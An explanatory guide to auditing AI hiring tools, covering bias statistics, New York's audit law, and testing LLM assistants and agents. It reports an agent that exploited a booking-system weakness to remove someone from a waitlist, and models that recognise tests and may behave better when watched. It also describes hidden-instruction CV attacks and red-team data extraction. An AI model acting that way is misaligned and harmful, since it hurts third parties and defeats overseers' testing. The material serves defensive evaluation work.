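New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* defines the groups an audit must cover as those that employers must report to the federal government each year. The EEOC also voted that day to end this reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). This may cause the city more trouble, because people could argue over which groups an audit must cover. The city could avoid these arguments by listing the groups in its own law.

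### Chance and small groups

An impact ratio doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap. For that, the auditor can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from sample to sample:

z = (0.30 − 0.23) / √(0.269 × 0.731 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)) ≈ 3.3

Here 0.269 is the share of all 1,800 applicants whom the tool recommends. If the tool really recommended men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

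The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the auditor can be confident that the two rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. This evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it meets the 0.8 limit and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. The employer can avoid the problem by stating in the criteria that the limit applies to the measured ratio.

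A very large sample can make a trivial gap statistically significant. If the tool recommended 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women, z would be 4.9 but the impact ratio would be 0.97. The auditor should report both figures.

Small groups have the opposite problem. Suppose another group has 20 applicants. If the tool recommends five of them, their rate is 25%, which is 0.83 times the men's rate, and the tool meets the four-fifths rule. If it recommends one fewer, the ratio falls to 0.67 and the tool fails. A tool that gave every member of this group the same 30% chance as the men would still fail about 24% of the time, and one that gave them half that chance would pass about 17% of the time.

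The city's rules contain the same 2% exclusion for small groups as Lam and colleagues' criteria. The law firm Paul Hastings points out that readers can work out an excluded group's ratio from the figures the auditor must still publish. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the exclusion because it removes some of the groups the law is meant to protect. In the 2020 census figures they cite, Native American women made up 0.11% of the city's population and women of two or more races 1.83%, so an auditor could leave out both groups if applicants resembled the population.

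Their objection is fair, but publishing a ratio for 12 people would not protect those people much either. In a small sample, the percentage threshold can even require the auditor to include a tiny group. One of the city's own examples has 168 applicants, of whom four (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, and nothing else had changed, their rate would have become the benchmark, and the ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35.

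The employer's criteria avoid this by applying only to groups of at least 100 people. For smaller groups, the auditor can combine several years of data if the tool hasn't changed, or read the individual applications.

### The flaw in the median measure

Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the city replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss a severe disparity near the top of the ranking. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply:

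| Part of the ranking | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (100 places) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Top tenth (20 places) | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The required audit would report perfect equality. The employer's recruiters read only the top tenth, where group A has nine times as many people.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) examined the median measure in *Local Law 144*, using constructed cases and real data. In the simplest case, both groups average 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The median measure gives a ratio of 1 however large the difference in spread. Yet a high cut-off favours the group with the wider spread, because more of its members have very high scores, and a low cut-off favours the other group. In another case, the lower halves of the two groups have the same scores, while the upper halves centre on 70 and 80. The median measure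 again shows almost no difference between the groups.

The real data came from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. The researchers checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, 20 comparisons in all. In four of them, whether some group's ratio fell below 0.8 depended on whether the researchers used the median or the company's cut-off. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off.

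The median measure missed a disparity in three of these four comparisons, although in one of the three the ratios were close (0.800 against 0.786). In the fourth it raised a false alarm, giving Asian candidates a ratio of 0.80 (just under the limit before rounding) when the ratio at the cut-off was 0.91. The two measures agreed in the other 16 of the 20 comparisons, but the cut-off of 50 is close to the middle of the scale, where they should agree best, and the screening tool's recruiters work much further up the ranking.

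Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would help a developer whose customers use many cut-offs. An employer that knows its cut-off should measure the ratio at that cut-off, as the researchers also recommend. The calculations the city requires are only a minimum, so the auditor can add the top-tenth ratio to the published results.

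### Why definitions of fairness conflict

The impact ratio compares how often the tool recommends people from each group, whether or not they are suitable. Equal ratios are therefore compatible with a tool that picks the right men and the wrong women. Other definitions of fairness take suitability into account:

- **Equal opportunity:** the tool recommends the same share of suitable applicants in each group, so its sensitivity is equal.
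- **Predictive parity:** the same share of recommended applicants are suitable in each group, so its precision is equal.
- **Calibration within groups:** the tool is calibrated for each group separately, so a 70% chance of being suitable means the same in every group.
- **Equal false positive rates:** the tool recommends the same share of unsuitable applicants in each group.

An imperfect tool can't meet all four if the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of applicants who are suitable. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable, and 20 of 100 in group B. The table shows two ways the tool could treat group B.

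| | Group A | Group B, option 1 | Group B, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |

Under option 1, suitable applicants in the two groups are equally likely to be recommended, and the same is true of unsuitable applicants. But group B has more unsuitable applicants, so the same 20% error rate produces more wrong recommendations, and precision there falls to 50%. Option 2 restores predictive parity, but makes an unsuitable applicant from group A four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B. The impact ratio also falls from 0.64 to 0.40.

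The general relationship, with b as the group's base rate, is:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × b / (1 − b)

If a tool has the same sensitivity and precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless its recommendations are never wrong or it never recommends a suitable applicant.

A calibrated tool can satisfy option 2. It could give every recommended applicant an 80% probability of being suitable, and give the others 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Under option 1, a calibrated tool would have to give recommended applicants 80% in group A but 50% in group B. An employer that set a single cut-off at 60% would then exclude everyone in group B, including its 20 suitable applicants. The employer could use a lower cut-off for group B, but US law forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race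 or sex.

The auditor should choose among these definitions by first considering who is harmed by each kind of error. In hiring, the person harmed most is a suitable applicant whom nobody considers, so equal opportunity is usually the best of the four for the screening tool. Predictive parity matters more if recommended applicants go straight to an expensive interview, because recruiters may come to distrust the tool's recommendations for a group if its precision for that group is low. Calibration within groups is essential if managers read the scores as probabilities.

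The labels may also be biased. If past managers underrated women, the tool may seem to satisfy equal opportunity while repeating their mistakes, and the difference in base rates may come from those same mistakes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the impact ratio doesn't need such labels, which makes it practical for a law that covers many employers.

For the screening tool, the auditor could first check the impact ratio in the top tenth, then measure equal opportunity on the random sample of applications that two hiring managers rated without seeing the scores. The sample has to be large because the measure uses only the suitable applicants in each group. As with the cut-off, the parties should choose the definition of fairness before the test.

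### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual test changes one detail of an application and keeps everything else the same. It applies the method of older matched-CV experiments to software. For example, an auditor could submit each of 1,000 applications twice, once from "Emily Clark" and once from "James Clark". Since the qualifications are identical, they can't explain a difference in the results.

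Suppose 930 applications get the same result under both names, 50 reach the top tenth only under the man's name, and 20 only under the woman's. If the name made no difference, the 70 changed results should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

If the tool relies on a language model, the auditor should also submit some identical applications twice to see how many results change. If the model compares candidates directly, the auditor should swap their order as well.

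In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used a related method on everyday decisions, including one about a job interview. They compared groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. For each group, they had a language model write 20 personas with names, backgrounds and preferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then played each persona in the same scenario and chose between two reasonable actions. They compared how often the personas in each group chose each action.

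Personas from different groups made significantly different choices in 506 of the 804 tested combinations of an activity and a characteristic such as race. In 20 scenarios about how to communicate, for example, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas.

The researchers were deliberately looking for disparities, and if a scenario showed none, they could generate a new one up to three times. The 506 cases therefore don't mean that 63% of everyday decisions are biased. But four attempts with a 5% false alarm rate would produce only about 150 cases by chance, so most of the differences are probably real.

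The study is still weak evidence about hiring, because the model played members of each group rather than judging them, as a screening tool does. The personas also differed in more than the characteristic being tested, so some of the stereotypes may have come from the model that wrote the personas. An auditor can avoid these extra differences by changing a single line of a real CV. Auditors also need to choose names carefully, because a surname that suggests an applicant's ethnicity may also suggest their social class.

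The researchers also asked 500 people which cases most needed review, and the job interview case came first. But participants sometimes excused a disparity because it matched their own stereotypes. For example, female personas were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another found it realistic. An auditor who asks a panel to review disparities should ask whether each one is relevant to the job rather than whether it seems plausible.

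Counterfactual tests can help employers find individual applicants to reconsider. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that replaces each applicant's protected characteristics, and close stand-ins for them, with those of the group that does best. The method then rescores the applicant and flags the decision if the new score would reverse it. In one test, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

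These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Barach counts people as harmed if changing their protected characteristics would reverse the decision, so the test partly checks the method against itself. The data were also about income and reoffending, not job applications. The method could still save time for an employer with thousands of rejections to review, but only if the tool uses the characteristics that the auditor changes.

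### Proxies

A tool can disadvantage women even if it has no data on applicants' sex. Suppose 10% of men and 45% of women have worked part-time, and the tool recommends 32% of applicants who have only worked full-time but 12% of those who have worked part-time. It will then recommend 30% of men and 23% of women, the same rates as in the first example. Part-time work is acting as a proxy, a detail that partly stands in for a protected characteristic.

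Changing Emily to James would not reveal the gap between groups, because the tool ignores names. The auditor therefore needs to compare groups to find the gap, and also to change other details one at a time, such as part-time work, a college or a hobby, which can show where it comes from.

The auditor can also train a simple model to predict applicants' sex from the information the tool uses, then vary the details that predict sex best first.

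Removing every proxy is rarely possible. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino give spoken languages as an example of a proxy for race, but an employer hiring a translator needs to know which languages an applicant speaks. Barach found that correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to meet the four-fifths rule, because even features such as education carried some information about protected characteristics.

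### Missing demographic data

Many applicants leave the diversity form blank. The city requires the auditor to report how many people are missing from the calculation, but even a small number can change the result. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 men and 800 women, another 200 people didn't state their sex and the tool recommended 40 of them. If those 40 were all men and the other 160 all women, the women's impact ratio would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. If the 40 were all women and the 160 all men, women would have a slightly higher selection rate than men. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor should report the range.

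New York City forbids guessing people's sex or ethnicity from their names in its required audits, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Random mistakes in such guesses make groups look more alike. If software mislabelled 10% of the men and 10% of the women in the first example, the measured ratio would rise from 0.77 to about 0.81, and the tool would appear to meet the four-fifths rule. Outside the city, an auditor might use guesses to look for problems, but shouldn't use them to clear a tool.

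An employer without enough data of its own can use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where the data came from and why the audit needed them. The employer can also use other employers' records if it is using the tool for the first time or has contributed its own records. Those other employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs.

Combining employers can hide a disparity that exists at each of them. Here is an example with two employers:

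| Employer | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Second | 80 of 800 (10%) | 42 of 600 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) | 1.01 |

Women do worse at both employers, but the combined figures look equal because more women applied to the employer that recommends a larger share of applicants. An employer that receives a combined audit should ask for separate results by employer and type of job, and repeat the test on its own applications as soon as it has enough.

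### Responding to a disparity

Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to do anything about a low impact ratio, but anti-discrimination laws may. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps in a US disparate impact case. The person suing must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An employer can work through the same steps before anyone sues.

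If a screening tool produces a gap between groups because it penalises part-time work, the employer should first check whether part-time work is relevant to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The employer could compare the later performance of employees who had and hadn't worked part-time. If there is no difference, it has little reason to let the tool penalise part-time work. The comparison covers only people the employer hired, so a small difference in either direction is not conclusive.

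Next, the developer should look for a version that works about as well with a smaller gap. It could remove a feature, retrain the model on better labels or give less weight to a doubtful requirement. The results might look like this:

| Version | Suitable applicants recommended | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 80% | 0.77 |
| Without part-time work | 79% | 0.92 |
| Without part-time work, colleges or hobbies | 66% | 0.97 |

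The second version is the best choice. It finds almost as many suitable applicants as the current version and removes most of the gap. The third version narrows the gap a little more but misses many more suitable applicants, including women.

US officials disagree about how much of this the law requires. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that selection procedures are presumptively related to the job and that an alternative must be equally effective. Under a strict reading, the drop from 80% to 79% might mean the second version doesn't count as equally effective. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders object to the presumption and say Supreme Court decisions have long supported the traditional approach. Either way, the employer can choose the second version, which applies the same rules to every applicant.

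The auditor should then retest the chosen version on applications that the developer didn't use when comparing versions, since the version that did best may have done so partly by chance. The retest should repeat the performance and career-break tests and cover every group, because a change that helps women could hurt older applicants.

If the new version passes but women still get fewer interviews than equally suitable men, the employer should look at what happens before and after the ranking. A job advertisement may discourage some suitable women from applying, or recruiters may pass over women the tool ranked highly.

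## Testing language models and AI agents

So far the screening tool has only scored and ranked applications. Suppose the developer now adds an assistant that summarises CVs for recruiters, answers applicants' questions and books interviews. The assistant runs on a language model bought from a frontier developer.

The tests in the last two sections cover only part of what this assistant can get wrong. A summary has no single correct wording, and the assistant may summarise the same CV well one time and badly the next. Applicants can ask it about anything. When it books interviews, it changes people's calendars, so a mistake can do harm before anyone notices it. The frontier developer may also update the model, which can change the assistant even if the screening tool's developer changes nothing.

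### Deciding what counts as a failure

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, has published a voluntary procedure for testing such products before launch, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The kit starts from five common risks, which the table applies to the assistant.

| Risk | Unacceptable outcome | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
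| Hallucination and inaccuracy | A summary credits an applicant with a degree they don't have | Compare summaries with the original CVs |
| Bias in decision making | Summaries play down women's experience | Change the name on a CV and compare the summaries |
| Undesirable content | The assistant insults an applicant who complains | Send it angry messages |
| Data leakage | It tells one applicant about another's application | Ask directly, then pretend to be a recruiter |
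| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A CV contains hidden text ordering the model to praise the applicant, and it obeys | Plant such text in test CVs |

The developer doesn't have to test all five equally thoroughly. IMDA describes the example of CREX, a start-up whose software turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into carbon reports. CREX first looked at how customers would use the product and decided that wrong emissions figures were its main risk. It also worried that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions.

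IMDA sets no universal pass mark, so the employer and the developer need to agree on a limit for each outcome before the test. They might accept one clumsy summary in 50 but no disclosure of another applicant's data.

### Building test cases from real use

Applicants' old emails to the employer are a good source of test cases, once someone has removed the personal details. The set should include misspelt, vague and angry messages, and conversations with several follow-up questions from the applicant. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A language model can write variations on the real messages, but someone who knows recruitment should check them.

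Public benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They cost less than custom tests and let buyers compare products. They are most useful for problems that look similar everywhere, such as offensive language. But a high score on a multiple-choice law exam is weak evidence that an assistant can explain a particular employer's notice period.

### Choosing and checking a grader

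Ordinary code can check whether the assistant gave the right closing date or put an interview in the calendar, but not whether a summary is misleading. People can judge that, but they are slow, so many developers have a second language model grade the answers against written criteria. IMDA warns that these automated graders can give inconsistent verdicts and may favour longer answers. A grader can also misinterpret the same things as the model it is grading.

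To check the grader, two recruiters should independently grade a few hundred answers without seeing its verdicts. If the recruiters often disagree with each other, the criteria need rewriting first. The developer can use some of these answers to improve the grader's instructions, but should keep the rest for a final check.

Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare, just as accuracy is when few applicants are suitable. Suppose 100 of 5,000 answers are bad. The grader catches 90 of them but also flags 245 of the 4,900 good ones. This makes the failure rate look like 6.7% when it is really 2%. If the developer knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the figure:

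true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false alarm rate)

= (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

However, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the developer estimated it at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.8%. It is safer to have recruiters read all 335 flagged answers, along with a random sample of the others to see what the grader missed.

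### Attacks by testers

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail and adapt their approach to its responses. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of test cases. It also suits attacks that take several messages. For example, a tester might pose as a recruiter, ask some harmless questions about a vacancy and only then request the names of the other candidates.

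IMDA recommends choosing testers to match the risk. AI specialists know the common tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, while recruiters know which disclosures would hurt an applicant. Ordinary users may find problems that neither group expects. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries test language models for cultural bias in their own languages. The testers found biased answers in everyday use as well as when they deliberately tried to provoke them. Gender bias was the most common kind, largely in situations involving women and caregiving, so the finding is relevant to checking how the assistant describes parental leave.

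Software can do some of this work. One language model writes an attack, reads the tested model's reply and revises the attack until it succeeds or the run ends.

Most applicants aren't attacking the assistant, so the share of test attacks that succeed isn't the product's failure rate. If testers break through in 12 of 200 attempts, that doesn't mean 6% of applicants will see a failure. But one successful attack can be enough to delay a launch if it exposes everyone's applications.

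### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the assistant handles 300 test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failure-free conversations.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100,000 conversations |
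|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean runs. The 30 to 50 prompts that IMDA suggests for a narrow topic are therefore enough to find common problems, but not to show that a serious one is rare. IMDA gets this arithmetic wrong in a footnote, where it claims that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

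The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the assistant always handles a given prompt the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 30 runs. The highest plausible failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Repeated runs are still necessary because they show which prompts the assistant sometimes gets wrong, but the developer also needs many different prompts.

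### Testing the parts as well as the whole

The main test should cover the complete assistant, because that is what applicants will use. Besides the model, the assistant includes the developer's instructions, the filters that block certain messages and the search function that finds passages in the employer's documents. A failure in any of these can spoil an answer from a good model.

IMDA recommends testing an application's individual parts too, even when the final answers look right. Suppose an applicant asks about parental leave and the assistant gives the correct number of weeks, but the log shows that it retrieved the holiday policy. The model probably guessed, and the answer may be wrong as soon as the employer changes its rules. The tester can also switch off one part at a time. If the assistant leaks no personal data with its output filter on but often leaks it with the filter off,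 its protection against leaks depends on that filter.

The developer should keep the test cases and rerun them whenever the frontier developer updates the model. The developer can't detect updates by hashing a model that sits on someone else's servers, so it needs a contract that requires notice of updates and, ideally, lets it stay on the old version until the new one passes the tests.

### Testing agents

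An agent can produce the right result in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in Australia in which someone asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have missed this.

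IMDA released a second starter kit, for agents, on 14 October 2026. Its four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The tester checks which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions.

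A tester could set up a copy of the calendar with invented applicants and ask the assistant to move one interview. The assistant passes if it moves the right interview, leaves every other entry unchanged, and emails only the people involved. The tester should then repeat the task with a clash in the calendar, a recruiter who lacks permission to make the change, and a CV containing hidden instructions. Agents have sometimes acted outside their test environments, so the copy should have no connection to live systems.

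Repeated runs matter even more for agents. If an agent does a task correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A recruiter who asked it to book eight interviews a day would see at least one mistake on more than half of days. To book all eight without a mistake on 90% of days, the agent would need to get each booking right 98.7% of the time.

An agent can also average 90% by always succeeding at nine kinds of booking and always failing at a tenth. It will then succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the kinds, and the employer could handle the tenth kind itself. The tester should therefore run each task several times and report how many tasks the agent completed every time, along with the average.

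### Singapore's pilot

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, tried this kind of testing on real products in 2025. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be in use or heading for launch, and its tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and used it.

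Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and in most cases a person was involved in the process. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 15 used language models to summarise text, 13 to answer questions from retrieved documents and 10 to hold longer conversations. Many combined several of these uses.

In one of the pairings, the specialist firm Prism Eval tested AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport Group. Prism Eval's software attacked the chatbot automatically and refined its prompts according to how misleading or unsafe the replies were. It tested for six kinds of behaviour, including misinformation, hate and help with illegal activities. In its account, IMDA explains the method but doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

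Participants found it hard to decide what to test. Most cared about accuracy, the rules of their own industry and harmful content. They also lacked suitable test data, and most had to build their own test sets. They rarely used public benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in products for outside users. They most often judged results by human review and automated graders, though many warned that automated graders needed controls. AI Verify Foundation concluded that human grading alone would be too slow at scale, but that human experts were still critical at every stage.

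The pilot shows that outside firms can test such products within a few months. It is weaker evidence that testing makes the products safer, because the organisations volunteered and the foundation's summary gives lessons about testing instead of results for each product.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD. Participants publish their methods but keep their results confidential, and they receive no certificate, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). IMDA published the final version of its first starter kit in January 2026. In April, Singapore proposed an international standard on benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

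The foundation has also begun to accredit testing firms and named the first five in October. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only a documented scope, so the employer should ask which kinds of test a firm's accreditation covers. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that the products a firm tests are safe.

### China's pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical targets for developers. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their official filing and registration. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and disclosing trade secrets.

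| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's output | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checks and at least 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of outputs contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

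The 90% minimum is in the main requirements, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. Assessors should update the question banks at least once a month. Providers also need a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important model updates.

It is a good idea to test whether a model answers the questions it should, as well as whether it refuses the ones it should, because a model that refused everything would pass a test of refusals alone. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't just block every sensitive subject.

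The 90% mark allows 100 unsafe outputs in a sample of 1,000, but users should see a much lower rate, because the questions are meant to provoke risky answers and the mark applies to the model's raw output, before the service's filters. A bigger weakness than this allowance is that all failures count equally, so a model could pass with 100 outputs that endanger someone's health and fail with 101 that contain mild stereotypes.

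Small samples also make the refusal test imprecise. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse would still pass a 300-question test about one time in ten. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. If the assessment draws on the same questions, the model may pass only because the provider trained it on them.

The employer could apply the two-way refusal test to the assistant, which should refuse to disclose other people's applications but answer ordinary questions about a vacancy. The employer would need to set separate limits for serious and minor failures.

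### What tests of the underlying model add

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer usually tests what it can do, such as finding security holes, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users. The developer publishes many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Government institutes in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere also run tests. They don't sell the model, and some have expertise in areas such as national security. If the results are bad enough, the developer can hold the model back.

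The screening tool's developer can use these results to choose a model and decide what to test more thoroughly. If a system card shows that a model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, the developer should plant more such instructions in its test CVs. But tests of the model can't show whether the assistant will find the right leave policy. The results may also not apply to the assistant's model if it has been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose, which IMDA warns can weaken a model's safeguards.

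### When a model recognises the test

A test that finds no problems is less reassuring if the model could detect that it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model questions about where the transcripts came from. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, therefore rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so models released since may do better still.

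Li and colleagues also review evidence from 2025. In one study of 1,000 transcripts, the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. In some Apollo Research experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one without prompting, or behave differently if it does. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *EvalDetectBench* cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal signals for being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed too. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

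A tester can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested in fewer than 1% of cases, according to Li and colleagues, but they may still have detected the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones internally. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

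Suppose the assistant gets through 300 conversations without a failure, but its reasoning mentions a test in 240 of them. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, only the other 60 provide much evidence about normal use, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. Even 5% is too low if the assistant recognised some of those 60 as tests without mentioning it. A failed test can also be misleading, because a model may act recklessly if it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real.

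The possibility that a model behaves differently during tests matters more for some questions than for others. A model is unlikely to get a closing date right only during tests, so the employer can mostly trust the accuracy results. The employer should be more careful with a result in which the assistant never misuses its access to applicants' data.

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the new model write it instead. This method is less suitable for agents, because the data they use, such as a calendar, may have changed since the original conversation. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress the internal signals that distinguish tests from real use, but a company that buys its model through an online service usually lacks that access.

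The developer can also compare test results with what happens after launch. If the assistant disclosed personal data in none of 3,000 test conversations but in eight of the first 3,000 real ones, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The developer should then restrict the assistant's access to applicants' data while investigating why the problem did not appear in testing.

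## The audit report and the decision to deploy

After testing, the auditor of the screening tool has a set of results, but the employer needs a conclusion it can act on. The auditor also needs the developer's records to check which version and uses of the tool the results apply to, and how the developer dealt with earlier problems.

### The records an auditor expects

| Record | Contents | How the auditor uses it |
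|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, who is in it and how people labelled it | To see whether the past hiring decisions cover applicants like the employer's |
| Model card | A model's purpose, test results, limits and unsuitable uses | To check that the developer intended the model for this use |
| System card | Similar information about a complete system, including its safeguards | To find known weaknesses in the language model behind the assistant |
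| Test records | The data, code, settings and results of every test, including failed ones | To repeat a calculation and count the developer's attempts |
| Change log | What the developer changed in each version, when and why | To decide which old results still apply |
| Incident log | Complaints, failures and repairs | To choose test cases and check that the repairs worked |

A developer that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to bring most of this together in the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the AI Act. The annex has nine headings: the system and its purpose, how the developer built it, how people can monitor and control it, why the performance metrics are appropriate, risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

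A responsible person must date and sign the test reports, which makes it harder to replace a bad result with a better one later. The developer must give the documentation to the authorities on request, but the Act doesn't require it to show customers the whole file, so the employer should ask for access in the contract.

### How complete the records are

Public documentation often omits the information a buyer most needs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers used software to compile a standard documentation file for each model, and the files averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. The model-card fields, which include limitations and ethical considerations, were only 20% complete on average. About 39% of the files named a dataset.

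Even the score of 54 is inflated, because every file got 20 points for basic fields such as its own serial number. But the software may also have missed information that developers wrote in ordinary prose, which would have lowered the score.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from the same platform. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% listed unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), by contrast, found almost nothing on performance metrics in the model cards it analysed. The two papers used different samples and scoring, so it's unclear how often a buyer will find usable test results.

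The studies agree that developers document technical details better than risks. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found gaps particularly in incident reporting and notes on uncertainty. A company that sells hiring software may keep better records than someone who shares a model for free, so the auditor should ask about a missing item before assuming that nobody did the work.

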